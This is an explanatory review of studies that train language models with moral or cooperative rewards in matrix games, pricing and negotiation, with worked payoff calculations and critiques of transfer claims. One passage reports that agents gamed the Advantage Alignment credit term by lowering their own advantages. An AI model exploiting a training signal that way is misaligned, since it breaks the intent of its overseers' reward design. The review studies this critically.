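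A clear gain in cooperation doesn't prove that training on cooperation caused it, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Researchers can check this by training a second copy for the same length of time on an unrelated task and testing it on the same reworded games. If that copy also becomes more cooperative towards the rival firm, the gain may not have come from the training on cooperation.

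## Moral rewards in one matrix game, tests in others

Tennant and colleagues trained copies of Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters, in the same game for the same length of time and varied only the reward. This design makes it possible to tell whether the reward caused a change in behaviour. They then tested the copies in four games not used in training.

Developers usually teach a model values by having people compare its answers, which leaves the values implicit. Tennant and colleagues instead wrote the values as formulas. They call these *intrinsic rewards* because the agent gets them for the moral quality of its own moves and not only for the points it wins.

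### The training game

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model received a short text with the payoff table (4, 3, 1 and 0), both players' previous moves, and a request for the move that would earn it the highest possible score. The text used "action1" for cooperation and "action2" for defection, and left out the words "cooperation", "defection" and "prisoner's dilemma" so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the game. The model had to answer with only a label.

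Most of the reported results come from training against tit-for-tat. In each of 1,000 training episodes, the model started from a randomly chosen previous round and played five more rounds, and the algorithm then adjusted its weights. Tennant and colleagues also trained pairs of models against each other, and used the main rewards to train models against partners that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. Each run had only one kind of partner. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds, and left out about one in six of the early runs because the model never gave a legal answer.

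### Four rewards for the same round

Let *r* be the model's points in a round and *r*′ its partner's. The four main rewards were:

- own points: *r*
- rule penalty: −3 if the model defects and its partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0
- joint payoff: *r* + *r*′
- own points with the rule penalty: *r* − 3 if the model breaks the rule, otherwise *r*

An illegal answer earned −6 under all four reward schemes. The rule penalty stands for deontological ethics, which judges actions by whether they follow rules, and the joint payoff stands for utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on everyone's welfare.

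Suppose the partner cooperated last time and cooperates again now. If the model defects, it gets 4 points and its partner gets 0. The model's reward is 4 under own points, −3 under the rule penalty, 4 under the joint payoff, and 1 under own points plus the penalty. If it cooperates, the four rewards are 3, 0, 6 and 3. The table gives the rewards in every case.

| Partner's previous move | Model's move | Partner's move | Own points | Rule penalty | Joint payoff | Own points with penalty |
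|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 4 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

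A model rewarded for its own points always does better by one point if it defects. A model rewarded for the joint payoff always does better by two if it cooperates, so it can earn the maximum by always cooperating, without comparing payoffs. The rule penalty makes cooperating better by three after the partner has cooperated and makes no difference after the partner has defected. When own points and the penalty are combined, cooperating is better by two after the partner has cooperated and defecting is better by one after the partner has defected, so the better-rewarded move is always the one tit-for-tat would make.

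### What the models learned in training

The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect almost every time. Tennant and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. But over five rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns at most 8 points, while one who always cooperates earns at least 12. The model probably learned to defect because the training algorithm credited each answer only with the points from its own round. If so, the moral rewards made cooperation immediately rewarding for the other models but didn't teach them that it also leads to more points later.

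The model with the rule penalty soon stopped defecting against cooperators. It also learned to cooperate in general, although its reward did not favor cooperating with a defector. The model rewarded for the joint payoff settled into mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat.

The model rewarded with both its own points and the penalty cooperated about half the time and avoided defecting against a cooperator. This fits a model that had learned tit-for-tat, because two tit-for-tat players would do the same if all four possible opening rounds were equally likely. Depending on the opening, they would keep cooperating, keep defecting or take turns cooperating, so each would cooperate in half of its moves on average.

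Training two models against each other gave similar results with the own-points and rule-penalty rewards, but somewhat more defection with the other two.

### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues also rewarded models for their own points for 500 episodes and then switched them to a moral reward for another 500. They call this *unlearning*, meaning that the model gives some principles more weight than before, not that it loses knowledge. The models became more cooperative, including when two of them learned together, but in training they did not reach the level of models given a moral reward from the beginning, which had twice as many episodes with it.

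The test results for these models are harder to interpret. Tennant and colleagues write that the retrained models played similarly to those trained only on moral rewards, but they also report that every model that had trained on anything else breached the two moral standards more often. The change may also have a simpler explanation, since in a game with two fixed labels a model could go from selfish to cooperative by switching its preference from action2 to action1. To tell whether its priorities changed as well, researchers need to see how it behaves when the labels and payoffs change.

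### Four new payoff tables

For the main tests, Tennant and colleagues renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" and replaced the payoffs with those of four other games. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so it still asked for the highest score and listed the cooperative move first in the table. The partner now moved at random, so it cooperated and defected about equally often. Each trained model played ten games of five rounds.

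| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates (cooperator, defector) | Both defect | Highest joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, both cooperate |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 8, both cooperate |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 5, one defects |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 5, both choose the same |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 8, both defect |

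In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, so neither choice is more cooperative than the other. In defective coordination, the players do best when both choose the move the experimenters call defection. In these two games, "cooperate" and "defect" are only names for the moves.

The measure was *moral regret*, the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the agent received. Under the rule, an agent has no regret if it never defects against a partner who has just cooperated.

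Every trained model followed the rule reasonably well in all the games, and the one trained on the rule penalty had very little regret. It mostly defected after a defection and almost never after cooperation. It had trained against tit-for-tat, so its different treatment of cooperators and defectors carried over to a new partner, new numbers and new labels. But the rule doesn't depend on payoffs, so changing the numbers is an easy test. An agent can pass it while ignoring the payoff table. It can also pass by always cooperating, as the model trained on the joint payoff did. In defective coordination, obeying the rule makes things worse, because it keeps an agent from the move that could earn both players 4 points instead of 1.

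The joint payoff is the harder standard because it depends on the payoff values. All the trained models had less regret in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and more in the other three games. This includes the model trained on the joint payoff, which almost always cooperated.

To calculate how much of this pattern a fixed habit can explain, suppose an agent always makes the same move against a partner who cooperates half the time. Regret here is the share of the highest joint payoff that the agent misses.

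| Game | Joint payoff per round if the agent always cooperates | Joint payoff if it always defects | Regret if it always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 17% |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 31% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 | 88% |

The calculation gives the same order that Tennant and colleagues found, with chicken better than the training game, the other three games worse, and defective coordination the worst. In the stag hunt, no strategy can earn more than 5.5 joint points a round against this partner, so even an agent that maximized the joint payoff would have had the same 31% regret as the model.

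In three of the four new games, always cooperating gives as high a joint payoff as working out the best move. The two strategies differ only in defective coordination, where the model chose wrongly. Its good results in the stag hunt and chicken are therefore no evidence that it was pursuing the joint payoff in those games.

Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. The training game may have taught the model to cooperate regardless of its goal, because mutual cooperation was always best there. Or the model may have been unable to take its partner's previous move into account. The second explanation doesn't fit defective coordination, because a partner that moves at random is equally likely to cooperate whatever its previous move, and defecting is best in every round.

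Regret measured by the joint payoff also doesn't show how well the agent itself scores. In the prisoner's dilemma against the random partner, an agent that always cooperates averages 1.5 points a round, while its partner averages 3.5.

### Labels and layout

Tennant and colleagues used new labels to test whether the models had memorised "action1" and "action2". The results rule out a habit that works only with those exact words, but the test prompt kept so much of the training prompt that the models could have matched the new labels to the old ones by their order. The team ran several further tests that bear on this.

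When the meanings of the original labels were swapped, the model trained on its own points looked very moral because it kept choosing action2, which now meant cooperating. The models trained on moral rewards looked worse. The table still listed the cooperative move first, so the models had followed the move's name instead of its position or payoffs.

Another test kept the new labels and changed the order of the payoff table. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When both were reversed, the model rewarded for its own points chose cooperation as often as it had previously chosen defection, and it appeared more cooperative than the models trained on moral rewards. An agent that based its choices on the payoffs would have made the same choices in any order. Perhaps the models relied on several cues at once, such as row order, column order and the numbers in the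 labels, and changed their choice only when most of the cues pointed the other way. No test separated these cues.

The clearest evidence comes from prompts without payoffs. Tennant and colleagues told the models only that they were playing a game with another agent and had to choose action3 or action4. Most of the trained models favored one label, choosing it more than 80% of the time, and the model with the rule penalty strongly preferred the label that matched cooperation in training. Tennant and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the learned values extend to any game, but acknowledge that the models may instead have mapped the new labels onto the old ones by their order, or learned to pick the lower-numbered label. The order of the labels is the better explanation, because nothing in the prompt made either choice cooperative.

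A test that named the game has the same problem, because its prompt mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and its usual payoffs but did not specify which label meant cooperation. The models' choices were closer to random in this test and in the story about the shared flat, though they still leaned the way they had been trained. When the prompt gave the same numbers in sentences instead of a table, the choices barely changed.

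The team repeated the training with reversed labels, but only with the reward for the model's own points, and the model again learned to defect. The training therefore works with either label, but this doesn't show that the model reads the table, because each label kept the same meaning throughout the run.

Comparing play before and after training would not settle the matter either, because the original model rarely produced a legal answer to the table prompts. Prompts that asked it to behave like a deontologist or a utilitarian did not help. The best comparison is therefore between copies trained on different rewards. Those copies behaved differently in every game, so the reward clearly mattered. But the label tests suggest that much of the difference was in which label each copy preferred.

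### Training on numbers, testing in unrelated environments

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests the same idea in settings much further from the training game. According to its abstract, the researchers fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language, then measured harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated subject matter. Training reduced harmful actions by up to 35%, but only when the training games were repeated public goods games rather than pairwise reciprocity games, and when the complexity of the environment suited the model's capability.

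If the result holds, it is stronger evidence of transfer than anything in Tennant and colleagues' tests, because an unrelated environment has no payoff table or pair of numbered labels for the model to recognise. It would also fit their label results. If pairwise training mostly teaches a model which label to choose, that training would not help in a setting without those labels.

An and Du's *MoralReason* addresses the same problem with moral scenarios described in words. Its data consists of 680 ambiguous scenarios with reasoning written according to particular moral frameworks, and the aim is for models to apply a framework to scenarios unlike those in training. A model trained this way may do well on a new scenario because the wording is similar to its training data, an explanation that training on numbers alone rules out.

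The 35% figure is the largest reduction, not the average, and it could be relative or in percentage points. If an agent took a harmful action in 40 of 100 situations before training, a relative cut of 35% would leave 26, while a cut of 35 points would leave 5. An agent can also do less harm by doing less of everything. A model that has learned to answer with single numbers might take fewer actions of any kind when put in charge of a character or a budget. Comparing task success with the harm rate would show whether this happened.

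Another report of pairwise training failing to transfer comes from *Beyond single agent safety*, a 2026 funding request by Yves. The project trains language models on two-player social dilemmas, with rewards based on moral principles, so that they will cooperate in GovSim, a simulation in which several agents share a limited resource. Yves writes that transfer from two-player, single-turn training "hasn't worked yet". This is weak evidence, because it is one researcher's unpublished account in a request for money to try more complex training, but it is consistent with the abstract.

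### Why a group game might teach something broader

The most interesting claim in *Pedagogical Games* is the contrast between group and pairwise training, which the abstract does not explain. The following explanations are conjectures.

Reciprocity gives a model little guidance outside a relationship between two players. Tennant and colleagues' rule penalty applies only when the model defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. A bystander in an unrelated environment has made no previous move, so the rule doesn't cover harming them. In a public goods game, free-riding harms everyone else in the group, including players who did nothing to provoke it. A model that learns not to free-ride may have learned something closer to "don't gain at other people's expense".

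In Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always lowers the model's score by one point and raises its partner's by three. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tests untrained models in a three-player public goods game that multiplies the shared pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. With a factor of 2.0, a player who contributes one coin gets two thirds of a coin back and so loses a third, while each of the other two gains two thirds. With a factor of 1.1, the contributor loses 0.63 coins and each of the others gains 0.37. A model trained on many such factors might learn to weigh its own loss against the other players' gains.

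However, a model rewarded for the joint payoff could again learn to contribute without looking at the numbers, because contributing everything maximises that payoff whenever the factor is above 1. This habit would still reduce harm in other environments, but it would also leave the model open to exploitation. A count of harmful actions would not show this, because an agent that gives way to everyone does very little harm.

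Another possible explanation is that a group game is harder to solve by a shortcut. In a two-player game with two moves, the previous round has only four possible histories, and a model can learn a response to each. With three players who may each contribute from 0 to 10 coins, there are 1,331 histories and no single partner to copy. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* uses three players because that is the smallest group in which something like a coalition can form. In such a game, a model may find a general rule easier to learn than a response to each history. But larger games also give a small model more ways to fail, and the general rule it learns may not be a moral one.

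The explanation may also be unrelated to groups, since the public goods games may have been more varied than the pairwise ones, or their prompts may have been longer and closer to ordinary text. Mistral-7B improved at other games after training on a public goods game, which is consistent with a special benefit from group games, but that experiment included no copy trained on a pairwise game for comparison.

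An experiment could separate these explanations, because a public goods game with two players who contribute all or nothing is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could train one copy of the agent on that game, another on the same payoffs shown in a table with two labels, and a third on a three-player public goods game, using the same reward and number of games for each. If only the three-player copy did less harm elsewhere, group size would be the likely cause. If both public goods copies did less harm, the wording of the game would be the better explanation.

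The condition that environments must suit the model's capability raises a similar issue. A game could plausibly be too simple for a strong model, which would solve it with a shortcut, or too hard for a weak model, which would learn nothing. Tennant and colleagues' small model sometimes failed to produce a legal answer even in a game with two moves. But if researchers try many combinations of model and game and then call the successful ones well matched, the condition only restates the results. It becomes a useful prediction if they measure difficulty beforehand, for example by how often the untrained model finds the best move, and then show that transfer depends on it. Until someone does this, a developer with a larger model cannot know which game to train it on.

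## Fine-tuning on economic games, tests in pricing and moral dilemmas

Tennant and colleagues trained their models by rewarding their moves. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) instead wrote complete answers, including the reasoning, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce them. They then tested the resulting agents on similar games and on two very different tasks: choices about self-driving cars and price-setting by two competing firms.

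This method, *supervised fine-tuning*, compares the model's output with a target answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the loss, which training minimises, as −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question and *y* is the answer with its reasoning. The loss is 2.3 when the model gives the target answer a probability of 0.1, and 0.7 when the probability is 0.5.

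Zhou and colleagues use a reward-based method as a second stage, in which the model writes several answers of its own and a program scores them. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely, whatever reasoning led to them. Supervised training also teaches the model to copy the reasoning in the target answers, so the model may pick up their layout and assumptions along with the preference behind them.

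### Two characters in one game

The training game was a *sequential prisoner's dilemma*, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. The roles are random, so a strategy *x* consists of three choices: what to do when moving first, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the average points from playing *x* against a partner who plays *y*, and let *ŷ* be the play that the agent expects. Lu and colleagues define two characters:

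- self-interested: U(*x*) = π(*x*, *ŷ*)
- moral: U(*x*) = (1 − κ) π(*x*, *ŷ*) + κ π(*x*, *x*)

The term π(*x*, *x*) is what the agent would earn if its partner used the same strategy. It represents Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues give this term a weight κ of 0.5.

One of the test games has payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10 for T, R, P and S. In the training answers, both characters expect a partner to cooperate 33% of the time when the partner moves first, 28% of the time after the character cooperates and 11% of the time after the character defects. These rates are averages from an earlier experiment with people. At these rates, a player who moves first earns 0.28 × 65 + 0.72 × 10 = 25.4 points on average by cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 25 = 32.2 by defecting. A player who moves second always earns more by defecting.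 The table averages over the two roles.

| Strategy | Expected own points | Points if both players use it | Moral utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | **39.3** | 25 | 32.2 |
| Cooperate first, defect second | 35.9 | 50 | 43.0 |
| Cooperate first, copy the partner when second | 31.8 | 65 | **48.4** |
| Always cooperate | 26.8 | 65 | 45.9 |

The self-interested character should always defect. The moral character should cooperate first and then copy its partner. The four strategies missing from the table do worse than the best one on both measures.

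### Four hundred worked answers

Lu and colleagues generated 400 training examples for each character, all from this one game. They drew whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100, calculated the character's best strategy, and wrote out the calculation, ending with three digits such as 1|0|0. In 320 of the examples, the best strategy differed from that of an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality. They picked the other 80 at random.

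The tests used six payoff tables in each of three games, with 50 runs per table. The games were the training game, a trust game and an *ultimatum game*, in which one player either splits 100 points equally or proposes an unequal split, and the other can reject an unequal split, leaving both players with 10 points. The test instructions told every model to maximise its points, so differences between the agents came from their training. Answers were limited to 20 characters, which left no room for written reasoning.

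### New payoffs and neighbouring games

A self-interested player who moves second has a clear best choice regardless of what it expects from its partner, so these decisions are the easiest to check.

| Decision when moving second | GPT-4o before training (%) | Self-interested agent (%) | Moral agent (%) | Self-interested formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return cooperation (prisoner's dilemma) | 98 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
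| Share the proceeds (trust game) | 95 | 55 | 88 | 0 |
| Accept an unequal split (ultimatum game) | 92 | 56 | 49 | 100 |

Training clearly changed behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. The original GPT-4o answered cooperation with cooperation almost every time, even when the prompt told it to be purely self-interested.

The moral agent also responded to payoffs there. It returned cooperation in every run of the five games in which 2R is greater than T + S, but in only 32% of runs of the sixth, where R is 45 and T + S is 100. In that sixth game, a version trained without identity cues in its instructions always defected first, defected after cooperation and cooperated after defection. An agent with a fixed habit of cooperating would not have found this strategy, which is the formula's best by a tiny margin and gives two players who both use it an average of 50 points, compared with 45 for mutual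 cooperation.

First moves are much weaker evidence. The self-interested agent made the cooperative first move in every run of all 18 set-ups, even though defecting is better in five of the six prisoner's dilemmas under the beliefs in its training answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was best. The cooperative first move was also always LEFT in both training and tests, so the agent may have just learned to choose LEFT.

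Transfer to the other two games was poor. The self-interested agent shared its gains in the trust game more than half the time. Some of this error may come from confusion, because the prompt is inconsistent about which first move gives the second player a choice. In the ultimatum game, both agents usually rejected low offers. When the proposer offered 15 points and kept 85, the self-interested agent always refused and the moral agent refused 98% of the time, even though refusing left them with only 10 points. Refusing goes against both agents' formulas, because accepting raises the agent's own points and never lowers the moral term. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini accepted every such offer without fine-tuning.

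Lu and colleagues also estimated κ from all the choices. It was 0.41 for the moral agent, close to the target of 0.5, and 0.17 for the self-interested agent, whose target was 0. Both agents kept some of GPT-4o's original reluctance to finish ahead of the other player, though neither formula includes it.

### Choosing a self-driving car

The first distant test came from a 2016 survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. In the scenario, a car carrying the respondent and a family member or coworker is about to hit 20 pedestrians, but it can swerve and kill its passengers instead. Respondents then rate from 0 to 100 how likely they are to buy a car programmed to save the most lives, and one programmed to protect its passengers.

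| Likelihood of buying | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves most lives, with family member | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Car that saves most lives, with coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Car that protects passengers, with family member | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Car that protects passengers, with coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

Lu and colleagues explain the self-interested agent's drop from 88 to 20 as a response to higher personal stakes. But the agent's formula counts only its own payoff, and the respondent dies in both versions if the car swerves. A self-interested buyer should want the car that protects passengers, which this agent rated at almost zero. The moral agent treated family and coworkers equally, as Lu and colleagues point out, but its ratings for the life-saving car are almost the same as the untrained model's, so they are little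 evidence that training changed anything.

Another possible explanation is that the self-interested agent learned to give all-or-nothing answers, since its training answers consisted of zeros and ones. Its 200 ratings of the life-saving car with a family member have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 40.1, which is possible only if every rating was 0 or 100.

### Setting prices against a rival

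In the pricing test, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = 100 e^(8 − 4*p*₁) / (e^(8 − 4*p*₁) + e^(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1)

Two firms that each maximise their own profit in a single round charge 1.473, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925. Pairs of identical agents played three runs of 300 rounds, and Lu and colleagues averaged the prices over the last 20 rounds. They used two prompts, one that stressed long-run profit and warned against undermining it, and another that encouraged risky exploration and said undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

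| Pair of agents | κ estimated from their games | Price, long-run profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested | 0.17 | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral | 0.41 | 1.639 | 1.436 |

The moral pair charged the least, and Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with Kantian preferences. Their formula predicts the opposite. A seller who asks what would happen if both firms charged the same price sees that both would earn more at a higher one. If both sellers have the same κ, the one-round equilibrium price is

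*p* = 1 + 1 / (4(1 − (1 + κ)*s*))

where *s* is each firm's share of the 100 potential customers at that price. With κ = 0 this gives the competitive price, and with κ = 0.5 it gives about 1.71. In repeated play, patient self-interested sellers can also keep prices high, so a high price alone doesn't show a moral preference. But neither formula explains why the moral pair priced below the competitive level with the undercutting prompt. The agent may have connected the phrase "the right thing to do" in its training instructions with fair prices for buyers, who don't appear in the formula.

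The prompt affected prices more than the training did. Changing the prompt moved GPT-4o's price by 0.31, while the largest difference between pairs given the same prompt was 0.20. With only three runs per pairing, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### What cooperating sellers cost buyers

In this market, cooperation between the players means higher prices for buyers, who aren't part of the game. The table shows what the moral formula would do if it transferred perfectly. *Buyers' surplus* is the difference between what the products are worth to buyers and what they pay. For this demand formula, it equals 25 ln(1 + 2e^(8 − 4*p*)).

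| κ of both sellers | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 61.4 | 49.9 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 |

At κ = 0.5, the sellers earn 16.8 more than self-interested sellers, and the buyers lose 21.6. At κ = 1, the sellers charge the monopoly price. This would count as successful cooperation under a joint score that includes only the players' points.

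The moral agents charged less than the self-interested ones, so buyers benefited from the formula's failure to transfer. The untrained GPT-4o, which had cooperated most readily in the matrix games, charged the highest prices. A developer who trains an agent to find agreements that suit both sides therefore also needs to specify whose interests count, especially if the agent will sell things.

### A preference or a way of reasoning

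If a preference transferred, the two agents should differ in each new setting in the direction their formulas predict. If the training instead taught a general way of handling questions, such as comparing options by calculation and answering decisively, both agents should change in similar ways. The training game provides good evidence for a learned preference, because the agents behaved differently there without writing any reasoning and the moral agent responded to the payoffs. Outside that game, a general way of handling questions fits the results better, because both agents charged less than GPT-4o with both prompts and rejected low offers that their formulas required them to accept.

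Fine-tuning also raised the model's score from 0.22 to 0.84 on a test of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. Neither formula accounts for this change. Lu and colleagues report it as a benefit, but it also suggests that the 400 examples changed more than how the model weighs payoffs.

Zhou and colleagues provide some independent evidence that reasoning learned in training can transfer. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 868 worked solutions to economics problems, then with rewards on 1,800 problems. They report that it behaved more rationally in games with other agents, although they had not trained it on any interaction. However, the training problems included questions about equilibria and repeated games, so the games were not entirely new to the model.

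*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a stricter test of an installed preference. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, to choose investments with a specified aversion to risk, then estimated that aversion from its choices on new menus. The estimates were 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors put both targets outside. The estimates are still close, and the model with the higher target was clearly more averse to risk. But the new menus were also investment choices, and they leave open whether the preference would persist in other domains or when the model reasons at length.

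The same approach would work for pricing. Researchers could train agents with κ at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and check whether their prices rise with κ, as the formula predicts. If the prices differ from GPT-4o's but not from one another, the training has probably taught a way of reasoning. Training another copy on equally long worked answers to unrelated arithmetic problems would show how much of the change comes from the format alone.

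## Agents trained to reciprocate, tested against exploiters

Tennant and colleagues' model trained on the joint payoff cooperated almost all the time, which left it open to exploitation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025, since revised), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tried to train agents that cooperate but also defend themselves. They then trained new agents to score as many points as possible against the finished ones, which is a harder test than a partner with a fixed strategy.

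### The three games

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds. The first is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its prompt labels the moves A and B and doesn't name the game.

In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both players can see both sets of values, which change every round. Both then propose at the same time how many of each item to keep. If the proposals for an item add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the game divides the ten items in proportion to the proposals:

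items received = 10 × own proposal / (sum of both proposals)

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had used a similar game to train small neural networks.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, has only ten coins to divide but adds private information and messages. Each player gets a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player whose hand wins and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to keep. The game reveals the hands and proposals before the next round, so a player who lied can expect the partner to find out.

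### One round of Trust-and-Split

Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, so each coin is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 point to Bob. If both tell the truth and cooperate, Alice asks for all ten coins and Bob asks for none. Alice gets 100 points and Bob gets 0, but Bob can expect the same favour when he has the winning hand.

If Bob also asks for all ten coins, each player gets five. Alice then earns 50 points instead of 100, and Bob earns 5 instead of 0. Bob could also claim to have paper. If Alice believed him and asked for nothing, he would get all ten coins, but they would still be worth only 10 points to him.

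Alice asks for everything whether she is cooperative or greedy, because she has the winning hand. The two strategies differ only for the player with the losing hand. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so the average points per round are:

| Own strategy | Partner cooperates (own / partner) | Partner is greedy (own / partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 / 50 | 25 / 52.5 |
| Be greedy | 52.5 / 25 | 27.5 / 27.5 |

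The temptation to defect in this prisoner's dilemma is unusually weak. A player who cooperates gives up 2.5 points a round, and the partner gains 25. In the first game, the player gives up 1 or 2 points and the partner gains 3 or 4.

### Ordinary training produces greedy agents

Piche and colleagues first trained several open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each player learned from its own points and treated its partner as a fixed part of the game. The models trained in self-play, with one set of weights playing both sides.

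As in the reward stage of Zhou and colleagues' training, the algorithm scores each move by its *advantage*, which is the points the agent collected from that round onward minus the average in other games played with the same random draws. Later points count slightly less. For example, suppose an agent collects 300, 260, 220 and 220 points from round 3 onward in four games with the same hands. The advantage in the first game is 300 minus the average of the other three, or about +67. In each of the last two games it is −40.

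All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative and drifted towards defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma became greedy straight away. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for the maximum of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then both asked for all the coins.

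Researchers have known since the 1990s that small networks trained this way learn to defect. Piche and colleagues found that the social norms language models pick up from human text did not prevent this. When a partner doesn't yet retaliate, a learner has no reason to avoid defecting, so its initial habit of cooperating wears away.

### Opponent shaping

*Opponent shaping* means training an agent to account for how its moves will change what its partner learns, which ordinary training leaves out. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method called LOLA, which simulated the partner's next learning step. In a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model with billions of them.

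*Advantage Alignment*, the method of Duque and colleagues, gets a similar effect without the simulation. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent's points depend partly on its partner's moves, so the agent gains if the partner repeats the moves that were good for the agent.
2. The partner is assumed to be a learner that picks a move more often the more points it expects from that move.
3. What the partner can expect from a move depends partly on how the agent treats it in later rounds.
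4. The agent should therefore help the partner after rounds that went well for the agent, and hurt it after rounds that went badly.

In the training algorithm this becomes a small change to the number that scores each move. For one agent and one partner, it is

Cₜ = Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

- Cₜ is the credit for what the agent wrote in round *t*. Positive credit makes that text more likely in future, and negative credit makes it less likely.
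- Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in round *t*.
- Bₜ is the partner's advantage in round *t*, which is positive if the partner did better from that round onward than in the comparison games.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the game has gone well for the agent so far.
- γ (gamma) is a discount a little below 1, which makes recent rounds count more than distant ones.
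- β (beta) sets how much the second term matters. If β is 0, the formula becomes ordinary training.

The second term multiplies how well the agent has done by how well its partner does now, so it is positive when the two have the same sign. Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and there has been one earlier round, in which the agent's advantage was either +2 or −2. Cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and defecting has the opposite advantages. If the agent's earlier advantage was +2, the credit for cooperating is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.12.

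| Earlier round | Move now | Credit in ordinary training | Credit with joint reward | Credit in Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the agent | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.12 |
| Good for the agent | Defect | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1.12 |
| Bad for the agent | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1.5 | −2.12 |
| Bad for the agent | Defect | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2.12 |

Advantage Alignment can produce reciprocity because it is the only one of the three methods that makes the better move depend on what happened before. Ordinary training always favours defecting, and a joint reward always favours cooperating.

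However, the formula doesn't account for who was responsible for the earlier result. And because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, an agent that does badly can earn credit by making its partner do badly too. Piche and colleagues found that when β was too large, agents could exploit this by lowering their own advantages. For each game, they therefore chose the smallest β that reliably steered training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

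### Avoiding the greedy trap

Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term has no effect on average once the players are in an equilibrium. Two players who always defect are in an equilibrium, so the formula can't end mutual defection once it is established, though it can keep agents from starting to defect on each other.

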